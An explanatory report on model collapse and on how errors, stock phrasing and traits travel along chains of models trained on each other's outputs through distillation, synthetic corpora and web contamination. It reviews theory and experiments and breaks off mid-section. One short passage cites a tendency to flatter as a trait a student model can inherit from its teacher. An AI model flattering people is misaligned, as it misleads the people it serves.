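# How errors and values pass through chains of AI models trained on one another's outputs

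## How models come to be trained on other models' outputs

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build one by adjusting its parameters (also called weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Until about 2022, people had written nearly all of that text. Now a good part of it comes from other models. Developers include some of this text on purpose and some by accident, and it can pass an older model's mistakes and habits to a newer one. The newer model then writes text that may help to train a third. The work of three groups of researchers bears on what such a chain loses, keeps or strengthens. Some study model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety when developers train models repeatedly on model-written data. Others measure how closely one model copies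 another. The oldest group, manuscript scholars, worked out which scribe had copied from whom long before there were computers.

### Three ways for one model to shape another

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It writes by drawing one, adding it to the text and starting again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product over its steps, as Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write it:

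$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next.

The most direct way for one model to shape another is weight descent, in which a developer takes a finished model's weights and trains them further on a smaller set of examples, a step called fine-tuning. The new model starts as an exact copy of the old one and diverges from it during this training.

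In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying the teacher's parameters. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named the method and worked it out for classifiers, networks that sort an image or a sound into one of several classes. They proposed thinking of a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. People tend to identify that knowledge with the network's parameters, they argued, which makes it hard to see how it could move to a network with a different structure. Much of the mapping is in the probabilities the network gives to wrong answers. For example, a network that recognises a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two carries information that the label "BMW" alone lacks.

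Probabilities that small hardly affect training unless something enlarges them, which is the job of the temperature $T$. The network computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Normally $T=1$, and a higher value flattens the result. Take three classes with scores of 10, 5 and 0. At $T=1$ their probabilities are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005; at $T=5$ they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The student trains on two objectives at once, its match with the teacher's softened probabilities and its match with the correct label:

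$$L=\alpha\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)},q^{(T)}\big)+(1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,q^{(1)}\big),\qquad H(p,q)=-\sum_i p_i\log q_i$$

Here $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature $T$, $y$ is the correct label, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the label term and the softened term. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the label term. The softened term's gradients shrink as $1/T^2$, so it is multiplied by $T^2$ to compensate. Once trained, the student runs at $T=1$.

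"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested this kind of training on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's outputs at $T=20$, it made 74. In a further test, every 3 was removed from the student's training examples. The student still misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and only 14 after its bias towards answering "3" was raised. That correction was tuned on the test images, so the second figure overstates how well the method works. Even without the correction, the student recognised 87% of the threes, though it had met that digit only as a small probability attached to other digits. Removing an item from the training examples therefore does not reliably keep it out of the student.

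For language models the same idea applies at every token. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the loss at a point $c$ in a text as

$$\ell(c)=-\sum_{a}p(a\mid c)\,\log q(a\mid c)$$

with the sum running over a vocabulary that teacher and student share. To compute it a developer needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model need not disclose.

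Training on sampled text requires neither the teacher's probabilities nor a shared vocabulary. The teacher writes answers, the student trains on them as ordinary text, and the loss becomes $-\log q(a^*\mid c)$, where $a^*$ is the token the teacher produced. Averaged over many unfiltered samples, this loss approaches the full loss above. The sampled text is therefore a noisy estimate of the teacher's probabilities, and the noise is worst for rare outputs. A word that appears in one in a thousand of the teacher's sentences has about a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 500 sentences.

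Matching probabilities and training on sampled text are both output descent. Either can pass on behaviour, because outputs record behaviour. An investigator can look for evidence of weight descent by comparing the models' parameters directly, if the developer has published them. Output descent leaves only a resemblance in behaviour, which can also have other causes, such as training on the same books.

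*LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) describes a small model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, an existing open model, on 800,000 curated examples that train it to mimic the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It has the same 28 layers and internal dimensions as Qwen, so someone inspecting its architecture could tell that it descends from Qwen, but not that it learned its way of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

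### How the chains form

The most obvious route is deliberate distillation. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) notes that developers often improve reasoning models, such as Phi-4-reasoning, by training them on worked solutions that a teacher model wrote. Some developers use their own models or open ones as teachers, and several US companies allege that competitors have used theirs without permission. Distillation can involve more than one earlier model. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the makers of Light-R1 began with 79,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For a second stage, they used a 32-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 to help select questions, though not to write any of the training text. They kept only the questions that the student usually failed and that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes but not always answered correctly.

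Song and Zheng's survey covers on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. The teacher does this even after the student makes a mistake that no teacher-written answer would contain. Because the student writes the training text, a search for the teacher's phrases would find mostly the student's wording.

A second route is pretraining on synthetic corpora, which are large bodies of model-written text. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model acquires its general command of language. Good human text is running short, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes synthetic text as the field's solution. The makers of one corpus, Nemotron-CC, had models rephrase two trillion tokens, and several recent models used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. Rephrased text may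 keep the facts of a human-written page, but its wording comes from the model. Other corpora contain material that a model wrote from scratch. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic question-and-answer sets, code reviews and translations between programming languages among the 10.6 trillion tokens used to train the model Mellum2. The subtitle of *It's All Training* (2026) describes a "fully synthetic" recipe.

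Developers also refine a model using its own outputs. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe training in alternating stages. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, then had it produce many answers, kept the ones that passed a check (rejection sampling) and trained on those. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) cautions that human-looking patterns in the model's reasoning may owe much to what its developers selected or corrected during this process.

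In the same pipeline, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, could also influence DeepSeek-R1 in a less obvious way, through the reward model for helpfulness. To build it, Guo and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 four times which of two answers was better and kept the pairs with a clear winner. They trained the reward model on 66,000 such pairs, then used it to score DeepSeek-R1's answers near the end of training. The older model's preferences could therefore shape the newer one, even though this step gave it no text to imitate.

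The last route is accidental. Guo and colleagues state that DeepSeek-R1's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added. They observed that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. Any developer who trains on a web crawl runs the same risk.

Because models can learn from one another by all these routes, "chain" is a simplification. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents these relationships as a directed graph. An arrow runs from each model to every model that learns from its outputs, a loop marks a model that learns from its own outputs, and a source of natural data has no incoming arrows. A generation is one step along an arrow, and a lineage is the set of models connected by descent, through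 either outputs or weights.

### How much of the web models have written

The amount of model-written text that enters training data by accident depends on how much of it is on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share at 23.6% of crawlable pages in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. This figure includes pages that a person wrote and a model revised.

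They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for training language models. The snapshots run from January 2019 to August 2026. They sorted sites into six tiers by how well other sites link to them, sampled within each tier, and reweighted the results to represent the archive as a whole.

Detectors of AI text make too many errors for a raw count of flagged pages to be reliable, so the study estimates the detectors' error rates along with the share of AI text. Open Pangram, a language model that its developer fine-tuned to recognise AI writing, scored every page. Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two language models, scored the pages containing English. The researchers measured false alarms on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when models had written almost nothing on the web. Open Pangram flagged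 4.5% of the English-only pages in those snapshots and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The researchers measured misses on collections of known AI text, where Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully generated English passages in the main test set and 36% of passages in other languages.

By this reckoning the share grew by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, by 4.6 a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 a year since. The growth is uneven:

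| Pages, August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Least-linked sites | 27.5% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

A developer who favours well-linked or institutional sites would take in much less AI text than the average suggests. AI text's share of pages can also differ from its share of training tokens, because developers filter and weight what they crawl.

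The estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The interval is valid only if the detectors' error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. When a detector flags more pages, either more pages contain AI text or the detector is wrongly flagging more human text, and it is impossible to tell which from the flags alone. Visokay and colleagues acknowledge this. If they assume no shift, their estimate rises to 27.7%, but that model fits the data much worse. When they let the false-alarm rate vary over time in a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, with a decline late in the series where the main model shows acceleration. The Binoculars detector helps little, because the fitted model puts its accuracy close to chance on real web pages from before 2022. The study excludes social media behind logins and pages with under 500 characters of text.

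*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower share. It found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026, and on over a third of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues, for English-only pages, is 32.8%, about three times as high. Both teams used Open Pangram. According to the methodology that Pew Research Center published with the essay, its researchers counted every page that scored 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1 and did not correct for errors. They also ran the detector on the whole body text of each page, while Visokay and colleagues first removed menus and other boilerplate. Visokay and colleagues calculate that without this step the detector would flag 13 to 19% of English pages. They describe that range as bracketing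 Pew's 10%, but 10% lies below it, and part of the gap remains unexplained. One page in four is the best available estimate for the whole crawlable web, but its true uncertainty is far wider than 1.5 percentage points.

### What can travel along a chain

Suppose a teacher model gives the wrong year for a treaty. Student models trained on its answers may repeat the mistake. A factual error like this appears in particular sentences, so anyone with a reference book can find and remove it.

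Suppose the teacher model opens nine letters in ten with the same phrase, where people would use dozens of different ones. Each letter may be faultless, so a reader can detect the loss of variety only by counting opening phrases across many letters.

A trait is a lasting disposition of a model, such as a preference, a political lean or a tendency to flatter. It is neither true nor false, and a model can have one without performing any worse. A developer who keeps only correct answers will remove the wrong year but keep the stock phrase and the flattery.

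Xie and Hu distinguish model collapse from the passing of traits in three ways. Collapse always lowers performance, while an inherited trait may be harmless. Experimenters put the trait into the teacher, while collapse arises without intervention. The studies of traits covered a single distillation, while collapse unfolds over many. The first is a difference in kind, but the other two mostly reflect how researchers have set up their experiments so far. Xie and Hu add that it is worth investigating whether traits survive several rounds of distillation.

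Manuscript scholars have long dealt with inherited mistakes. Scribes repeated the mistakes in the manuscripts they copied and added their own. Those earlier manuscripts are often lost, much as a model's training data are often secret. Scholars infer a family tree of the copies, called a stemma, from the readings the copies share.

Manuscript scholars and AI researchers use the word "contamination" differently. Manuscript scholars call a copy contaminated when its scribe drew on more than one source, which this report calls mixed ancestry. This report uses "contamination" only for the unintended or undeclared presence of model-written text in a training set. The small Qwen model that learned from DeepSeek-R1 has mixed ancestry because it has one parent by weights and another by outputs. DeepSeek's base model is a case of data contamination because the web pages in its training data included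 answers from OpenAI's models.

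## The view that repeated copying degrades models

A finite sample of a teacher model's text can easily miss words the teacher rarely uses. A student trained only on that sample may never produce those words, and then later models in the chain cannot learn them from the student. People who think recursive training is destructive argue that such losses accumulate, because each generation can lose something more and cannot recover what earlier generations lost from its teacher's text alone.

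Most of the argument took shape in 2023 and 2024, in work on small models. Its best-known form, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), describes two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the distribution (its rare cases). In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less. Early collapse is easy to miss because rare cases barely affect an average score. It can still do harm because, as Shumailov and colleagues note, rare cases often matter most to marginalised groups.

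### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three sources of error. The main one is statistical approximation error, which occurs because samples are finite and would vanish if they were infinitely large.

Functional expressivity error comes from a model's limited ability to represent the data. For example, a single bell curve cannot match data with two humps, however much data there is, and will put too much probability in the valley between them. On its own, this error occurs only in the first generation, because the second model fits a bell curve to data that came from a bell curve.

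Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, such as the choice of objective or the built-in biases of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. It would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly expressive model. A procedure biased towards some kinds of answer pushes every generation the same way, so the chain can drift towards those answers.

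These errors can compound. A more expressive model can fit the data more closely, but it can also fit the noise. If it gives high probability to something that never occurred in its training data, it will generate examples of it, and the next model will learn from them as if they were real data.

### How rare words disappear

In the simplest case, the only error is sampling error. Suppose a simple model counts how often each word occurs in a text, then writes a new text of the same length by drawing words at random with those frequencies. The next model does the same with the new text. A word whose count reaches zero can never return, and the counts keep fluctuating until only one word is left. Shumailov and colleagues show that this outcome is certain and that each word's chance of being the one left equals its frequency in the original text.

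How long this takes is a separate matter, which Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out. If a fairly rare word occurs $\lambda$ times in the original text, its chance of surviving $t$ generations is about

$$1-e^{-\lambda g_t},\qquad g_1=1,\quad g_{t+1}=1-e^{-g_t}$$

where $g_t$ always lies between $1/t$ and $3/t$. The formula gives these chances of survival:

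| Occurrences in the original text | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that models this simple forget words slowly, at least when the words are reasonably frequent. But many of the distinct words in any text occur only once, and more than a third of those disappear at the first step.

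### Why the variance shrinks

The same thing happens to a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, under the replace regime, in which each generation is trained only on the newest synthetic data. Shumailov and colleagues' general setup allows a mixture of new synthetic data, the previous generation's data and original data, but their mathematical results use only new synthetic data. The published article originally set the wrong term to zero, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) fixed the error in *Author Correction*.

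Suppose the current model is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. It generates $n$ numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$, whose average is $\bar x$. The maximum-likelihood fit, which is the one that makes this sample most probable, has mean $\bar x$ and variance

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n (x_j-\bar x)^2$$

This is too small on average, because $\bar x$ lies at the centre of this particular sample and the true mean $\mu$ usually does not. The size of the shortfall follows from an identity:

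$$\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2=\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2+n(\bar x-\mu)^2$$

The left side has an expected value of $n\sigma^2$. The last term has an expected value of $\sigma^2$, since the average of $n$ draws has variance $\sigma^2/n$. That leaves $(n-1)\sigma^2$ for the middle term, so the expected value of $\hat\sigma^2$ is $\frac{n-1}{n}\sigma^2$. Each generation repeats the shrinkage, and after $t$ generations

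$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2$$

With $n=100$, the expected variance after 100 generations is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37% of the original. With $n=10{,}000$ it is still 99%.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance of the chain still tends to zero because the errors multiply. Suppose each generation multiplied the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average factor would be 1, but a rise followed by a fall would leave only 75% of the variance. The variance would grow enormously in a few chains, keeping the average constant, while it shrank in nearly all the others.

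In the Gaussian case the random factor is $\chi^2_{n-1}/(n-1)$, which averages 1 but whose logarithm averages about $-1/(n-1)$. These logarithms add up over generations, so a typical chain's variance falls roughly as $e^{-t/(n-1)}$. With $n=100$, a typical chain has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations, even with the unbiased estimate. The maximum-likelihood estimate adds a downward bias, which leaves a typical chain with only about 13%, well below the average of 37% across chains. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) likewise finds that bias in the estimator speeds up collapse but is not its only cause.

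The mean also changes by a random step with variance $\sigma^2/n$ at each generation. The steps shrink along with the variance, so the chain eventually converges to a single value. With the maximum-likelihood fit, the expected squared distance between that value and the true mean equals the original variance. Late collapse therefore leaves a model that always gives the same plausible but arbitrary answer.

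Suresh and colleagues proved that the number of generations needed for this collapse grows at most about linearly with $n$. For a model trained on billions of examples, this kind of sampling error would take far more generations to matter than any real chain of models has had. The Gaussian derivation alone is therefore not enough to support the claim that damage is rapid.

### A language model trained on its own text

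Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, less than a fiftieth the size of the Qwen student described earlier. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then gave it each 64-token block of the original text and had it write the next 64 tokens. They fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which formed a new training set of the same size. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

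Shumailov and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on real test text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. It was 115 before any fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. When they kept no original data and trained for five epochs (passes through the data), they reported a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Since they plot these results on an axis marked from 35 to 60, this most likely means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62. On that reading, copying undid about a quarter to a third of what the first model had gained from the real articles.

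In a second variant, they added a random 10% of the original data at every generation and trained for ten epochs. Performance fell only slightly, on a plot whose axis is marked from 32 to 42. The original data are probably the main reason the drop was so small, but the two variants also differ in length of training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the data.

Models in this chain lost rare material and also added errors of their own. Over the generations, more of their output became highly predictable to the first model, as the theory of vanishing tails would suggest. But other output became so improbable that the first model would never have written it. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

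Much of the later text was repetitive, so the researchers penalised repetition to test whether it was causing the collapse. This doubled perplexity compared with the original experiment, and the models remained at least as prone to collapse.

The design of the experiment affects the speed of collapse in both directions. The models generated text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step. This directly suppresses unusual wording, so the results reflect more than the effect of finite samples. However, the prompts always came from real articles, even in the variant that kept no original data for training, which probably slowed the collapse.

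*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) reports a longer experiment that measured diversity directly, as the average number of edits needed to turn one output into another, adjusted for length. Diversity fell by about 36% when the training set grew every generation and at most 1% of the added data was real. A larger share of real data slowed the decline but did not stop it.

### Image models and the preference for typical outputs

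Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied image models, training a new one from scratch at each generation. They initially trained StyleGAN2, a face generator, on 70,000 photographs. They also trained a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step, on 60,000 handwritten digits. They measured the statistical distance between real and generated images, the share of generated images that were realistic, and the share of the real images' variety that the generated images covered.

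When each generation trained only on the previous one's images, all three measures worsened within five generations. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces grew stronger each time because each model learned it as a feature of faces. By the tenth generation, the digits were illegible.

These loops sampled faithfully from each model, which developers rarely do. People prefer clean, typical images, so developers turn down the randomness or pick the best results. Alemohammad and colleagues represent this with a factor $\lambda$, which is 1 for faithful sampling and falls towards 0 as outputs become more typical. In the Gaussian case, each generation multiplies the variance by $\lambda$, on top of the effect of sampling error. At $\lambda=0.7$, five generations leave about 17% of the variance, however large the samples are. In the experiments with faces, $\lambda=0.7$ kept the images realistic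 but made them lose variety faster.

A bias toward typical outputs is the strongest reason to expect rapid damage in practice. Larger samples slow the losses from sampling error, but they do not reduce this bias. Developers introduce it whenever they lower a language model's temperature or discard unlikely tokens.

Alemohammad and colleagues also tried keeping real images in the training set. Keeping the full original collection at every generation slowed the decline but did not stop it, though later work on accumulating data disputes this finding. Adding enough fresh real images at each generation stopped the decline, and quality then settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first model was.

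### When more data stops helping

Developers usually improve a model by training it on more data, and they rely on scaling laws, which describe how its errors steadily fall as the data grow. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows how synthetic data can stop this improvement early. In the paper's simplest setting, a model memorises facts and answers correctly only if it has seen the fact in training. The fact of rank $i$ comes up with probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, so a few facts are common and most are rare, like words in a language. With $T$ real examples, the model's error falls as $T^{-c}$, where $c=1-1/\beta$.

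A teacher trained on $T_0$ examples has met only the facts down to about rank $T_0^{1/\beta}$. It can write any amount of text without ever mentioning the rest, so the student's error is

$$E\asymp T^{-c}+T_0^{-c}$$

where $\asymp$ means "equal up to a constant factor". Take $\beta=1.5$, which makes $c=1/3$, and a teacher trained on a million examples. Setting the constants to 1, a billion real examples would bring the student's error down to 0.001. A billion examples from the teacher would leave it at 0.011, and further examples would hardly help. After $t$ generations the second term becomes $t\,T_0^{-c}$, so the damage grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

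Dohmatob and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia, had it complete passages, and used the completions to fine-tune the next model. The first set of synthetic data was somewhat useful for training, but the second was much less useful. A smaller model, which they trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, lost whole skills when it learned only from synthetic examples.

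Mixing 2% real data into the training set in the Llama experiment greatly reduced the damage. The theory predicts that with a real share $\pi$, the error stays flat until the number of training examples $T$ reaches roughly $T_0/\pi$, then falls again. For a teacher trained on a million examples and a 2% real share, that is about 50 million examples. This prediction applies fully only to tasks with one right answer, such as arithmetic.

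Another paper led by Dohmatob, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), seems to contradict this. It proves that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Giving the synthetic data less weight also fails unless that weight is close to zero. Larger models generally degrade more if the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a synthetic share of 0.1% can halt progress.

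The two results concern different faults in the synthetic data. In the model with memorised facts, the teacher's text is correct but incomplete, so real examples can fill the gaps. In the later theory, the synthetic data follow a different distribution from the real data, so a student that fits the mixture will always be somewhat wrong about the real part. "Halt" means that the error stops falling as data are added, though it may already be very low if the synthetic data are close to the real data.

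Having some real data may also fail to protect a developer who trains on other models' outputs. Wu and colleagues define collapse as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. They proved that collapse in a network of models depends on which models learn from which others. In one of their examples, a model learns from a stable source and from a second model that trains only on its own outputs, and both models collapse.

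### Results from 2026

Work from 2026 is more exact about how errors build up. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, analysed chains in which a share $\alpha$ of each generation's training data is fresh and real and the rest comes from the current model. When each generation's error is small, the distance between the $N$th model's distribution and the real one follows

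$$D_N+C\asymp\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}(1-\alpha)^{2(N-1-k)}\,\varepsilon_k^2$$

Here $\varepsilon_k^2$ is the error that generation $k$ makes in learning to remove noise, and $C$ is a bias term. Fresh data reduce the weight of old errors. At $\alpha=0.1$, an error from ten generations ago has about 12% of the weight of a new one, and at $\alpha=0.5$ it has about a millionth. If every generation makes an equally large error, the sum levels off at about 5.3 times that error for $\alpha=0.1$ and 1.3 times for $\alpha=0.5$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, old errors stop losing weight and accumulate with each generation, as in the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues.

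Khelifa and colleagues also proved that the distance cannot vanish if the errors persist. A chain with a steady supply of real data therefore carries a permanent but limited error, which is a much milder outcome than inevitable collapse. However, the result requires each error to stay small, and the number of examples needed for this may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data.

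The simulations tracked a ten-dimensional mixture of Gaussians over 20 generations. With 90% fresh data the distribution stayed stable, and with 50% it blurred somewhat. With 10% it spread out, whereas the single Gaussian in the earlier derivation shrinks to a point. Collapse can therefore widen the range of outputs as well as narrow it, so a check only for lost variety could miss it.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, found damage that occurs before anyone fits the final model. A researcher with thousands of possible predictors, such as the activity levels of genes, often begins by screening them, which means keeping only those most strongly related to the outcome. If an earlier model supplied the outcome labels, screening ranks the predictors by how well they explain those labels. A gene that matters in reality may then drop out, and refitting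 on the remaining genes cannot recover what it contributed.

In the theoretical set-up, each labeller learns from fewer examples than there are predictors, so it captures only part of the signal. With 1,000 predictors unrelated to one another and 500 examples, each generation halves the weight of every relevant predictor on average, leaving about 3% after five generations. Early screening collapse begins when irrelevant predictors catch up with relevant ones in the ranking. In late collapse, the selection retains none of the original signal.

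Zhang and Chen tested this on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression measurements, using three screening methods and 100 random splits of the data. Over the generations, the selected genes moved away from those that screening with real labels would choose. To separate this damage from ordinary model collapse, they then fitted a final model to the selected genes using the real labels. Its predictions still worsened, so part of the harm came from the selection itself.

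### What a distance leaves out

Studies of model collapse mostly measure how far a model has moved from the original distribution, using perplexity on real text, the distance between sets of images, or excess error. These measures help researchers decide whether a chain is safe to continue. But each combines many changes into one number, which cannot be used to tell where a particular error entered. A perplexity of 55, for example, could result from one bad generation or nine slightly bad ones.

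The last model in a chain may hold no evidence of when material was lost. Suresh and colleagues point out that under the replace regime, later models depend on earlier ones only through the current training set. A word missing from the ninth model is therefore missing in the same way whether the second generation dropped it or the eighth. Experimenters who saved every generation can check when the word disappeared, but nobody has such a record for text that has passed through the open web.

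Even the formula of Khelifa and colleagues, which weights each generation's error separately, requires knowing the size of those errors beforehand, and it does not identify what any of them was. Errors that a model adds leave more evidence. The cross-hatching on the faces is visible in every later generation, and an investigator who finds the same odd pattern in several models can at least ask whether they share an ancestor.

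## The view that keeping real data prevents the damage

In most of the studies behind the pessimistic view, each generation learns only from the newest synthetic data. Developers rarely work this way. A web page from 2015 is still available after a company trains a model on it, so the next model can learn from it too. Some researchers therefore argue that collapse mostly comes from throwing old data away, and that errors stop building up once developers keep it.

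*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues for this view by comparing the replace regime with the accumulate regime, which keeps the original data and adds each model's output to it. No new human text is added, so the share of real data in the training set falls to a half, then a third, and eventually towards zero.

### Why the error stays bounded

They worked out the mathematics for linear regression, where a model predicts a number by multiplying each of $d$ inputs by a weight and adding the results. The first model learns its weights from $T$ real examples, whose labels contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. It then relabels the same examples, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from the new labels.

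Let $w^*$ be the true weights, $\hat w_n$ the weights of the $n$th model, and $e_i$ the error that the noise in batch $i$ causes in a model fitted to that batch alone. Under replacement, each model inherits its predecessor's errors and adds one of its own:

$$\hat w_n=w^*+e_1+e_2+\dots+e_n$$

The noise in each batch is independent, so the variances add. The expected squared error is therefore $n$ times the first model's error, $v=\sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$.

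Under accumulation, the model fits all the batches together. Because every batch has the same inputs, the result is the average of the fits to the separate batches. The first $n$ batches average to $\hat w_n$, and the newest one alone would give $\hat w_n+e_{n+1}$. Therefore

$$\hat w_{n+1}=\frac{n\,\hat w_n+(\hat w_n+e_{n+1})}{n+1}=\hat w_n+\frac{e_{n+1}}{n+1}$$

The error from batch $i$ enters with weight $1/i$, and its variance with weight $1/i^2$. The expected squared error is

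$$v\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v\approx 1.64\,v$$

however long the chain is. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a regime that replaces the old data but lets the synthetic set grow as fast as the accumulated one would. Its error grows as $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$, which has no limit. Relative to the first model's error, the three regimes give:

| Generation | Replace | Replace, growing set | Accumulate |
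|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Most of the reduction in the table comes from the larger training set, but the error stays bounded only if each generation keeps the old examples. Accumulation does not correct the first model's error, $e_1$, which stays at full strength in every later model. The tenth generation's error adds only a hundredth as much variance. In a very long chain, about 61% of the expected squared error comes from the first model.

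### Language models that keep their old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the idea on small language models with 9 to 126 million parameters. The original data were TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experiment therefore tests the value of keeping the original data, even when people didn't write it. At each generation, the researchers trained a new model from scratch and had it write a new dataset the same size as the original.

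By the fourth generation, the smallest model's perplexity on the test stories had risen from 6.2 to 10.9 under replacement and fallen to 5.7 under accumulation. When the replacement set grew to match the accumulated one, perplexity rose only to 8.8. The largest model's perplexity rose from 5.5 to 9.3 under replacement and fell to 4.9 under accumulation. The improvement under accumulation does not show that the synthetic stories were useful, because later models also trained for more steps on their larger sets.

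Lowering the temperature to 0.3, which favours typical outputs, made the difference much larger. The smallest model's perplexity reached about 340 by the fourth generation under replacement but stayed at 5.8 under accumulation. Keeping the original stories was still enough to protect the average score.

Image models did less well. When data accumulated, the test error of a model trained on photographs of faces still rose, though much more slowly than when data was replaced. The faces it generated still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. The model could still reconstruct glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them.

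Training on all the accumulated data also takes more compute as the pool grows. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Kazdan and colleagues in which each model trains on only a sample of that data. Test loss appeared to stabilise, but there was no proof that it must.

### Adding new human text without labels

The web also gains new human text every year. Earlier guarantees for chains with a supply of real data relied on demanding conditions. Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2024 that retraining on a mixture of real and synthetic data is stable if the first model is already close to the real distribution and the share of real data is large enough. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the proof has each model start from its predecessor's parameters, and they know of no leading developer that does this. Other proofs assume that the developer can tell real samples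 from synthetic ones.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, drop these assumptions. Their chain begins with $N_1$ real samples from a Gaussian. Round $t$ adds $b_t$ new samples, each real with probability $r_t$ and otherwise drawn from the current model. The next model fits a mean and covariance to the whole pool of $N_{t+1}$ samples, treating them all alike.

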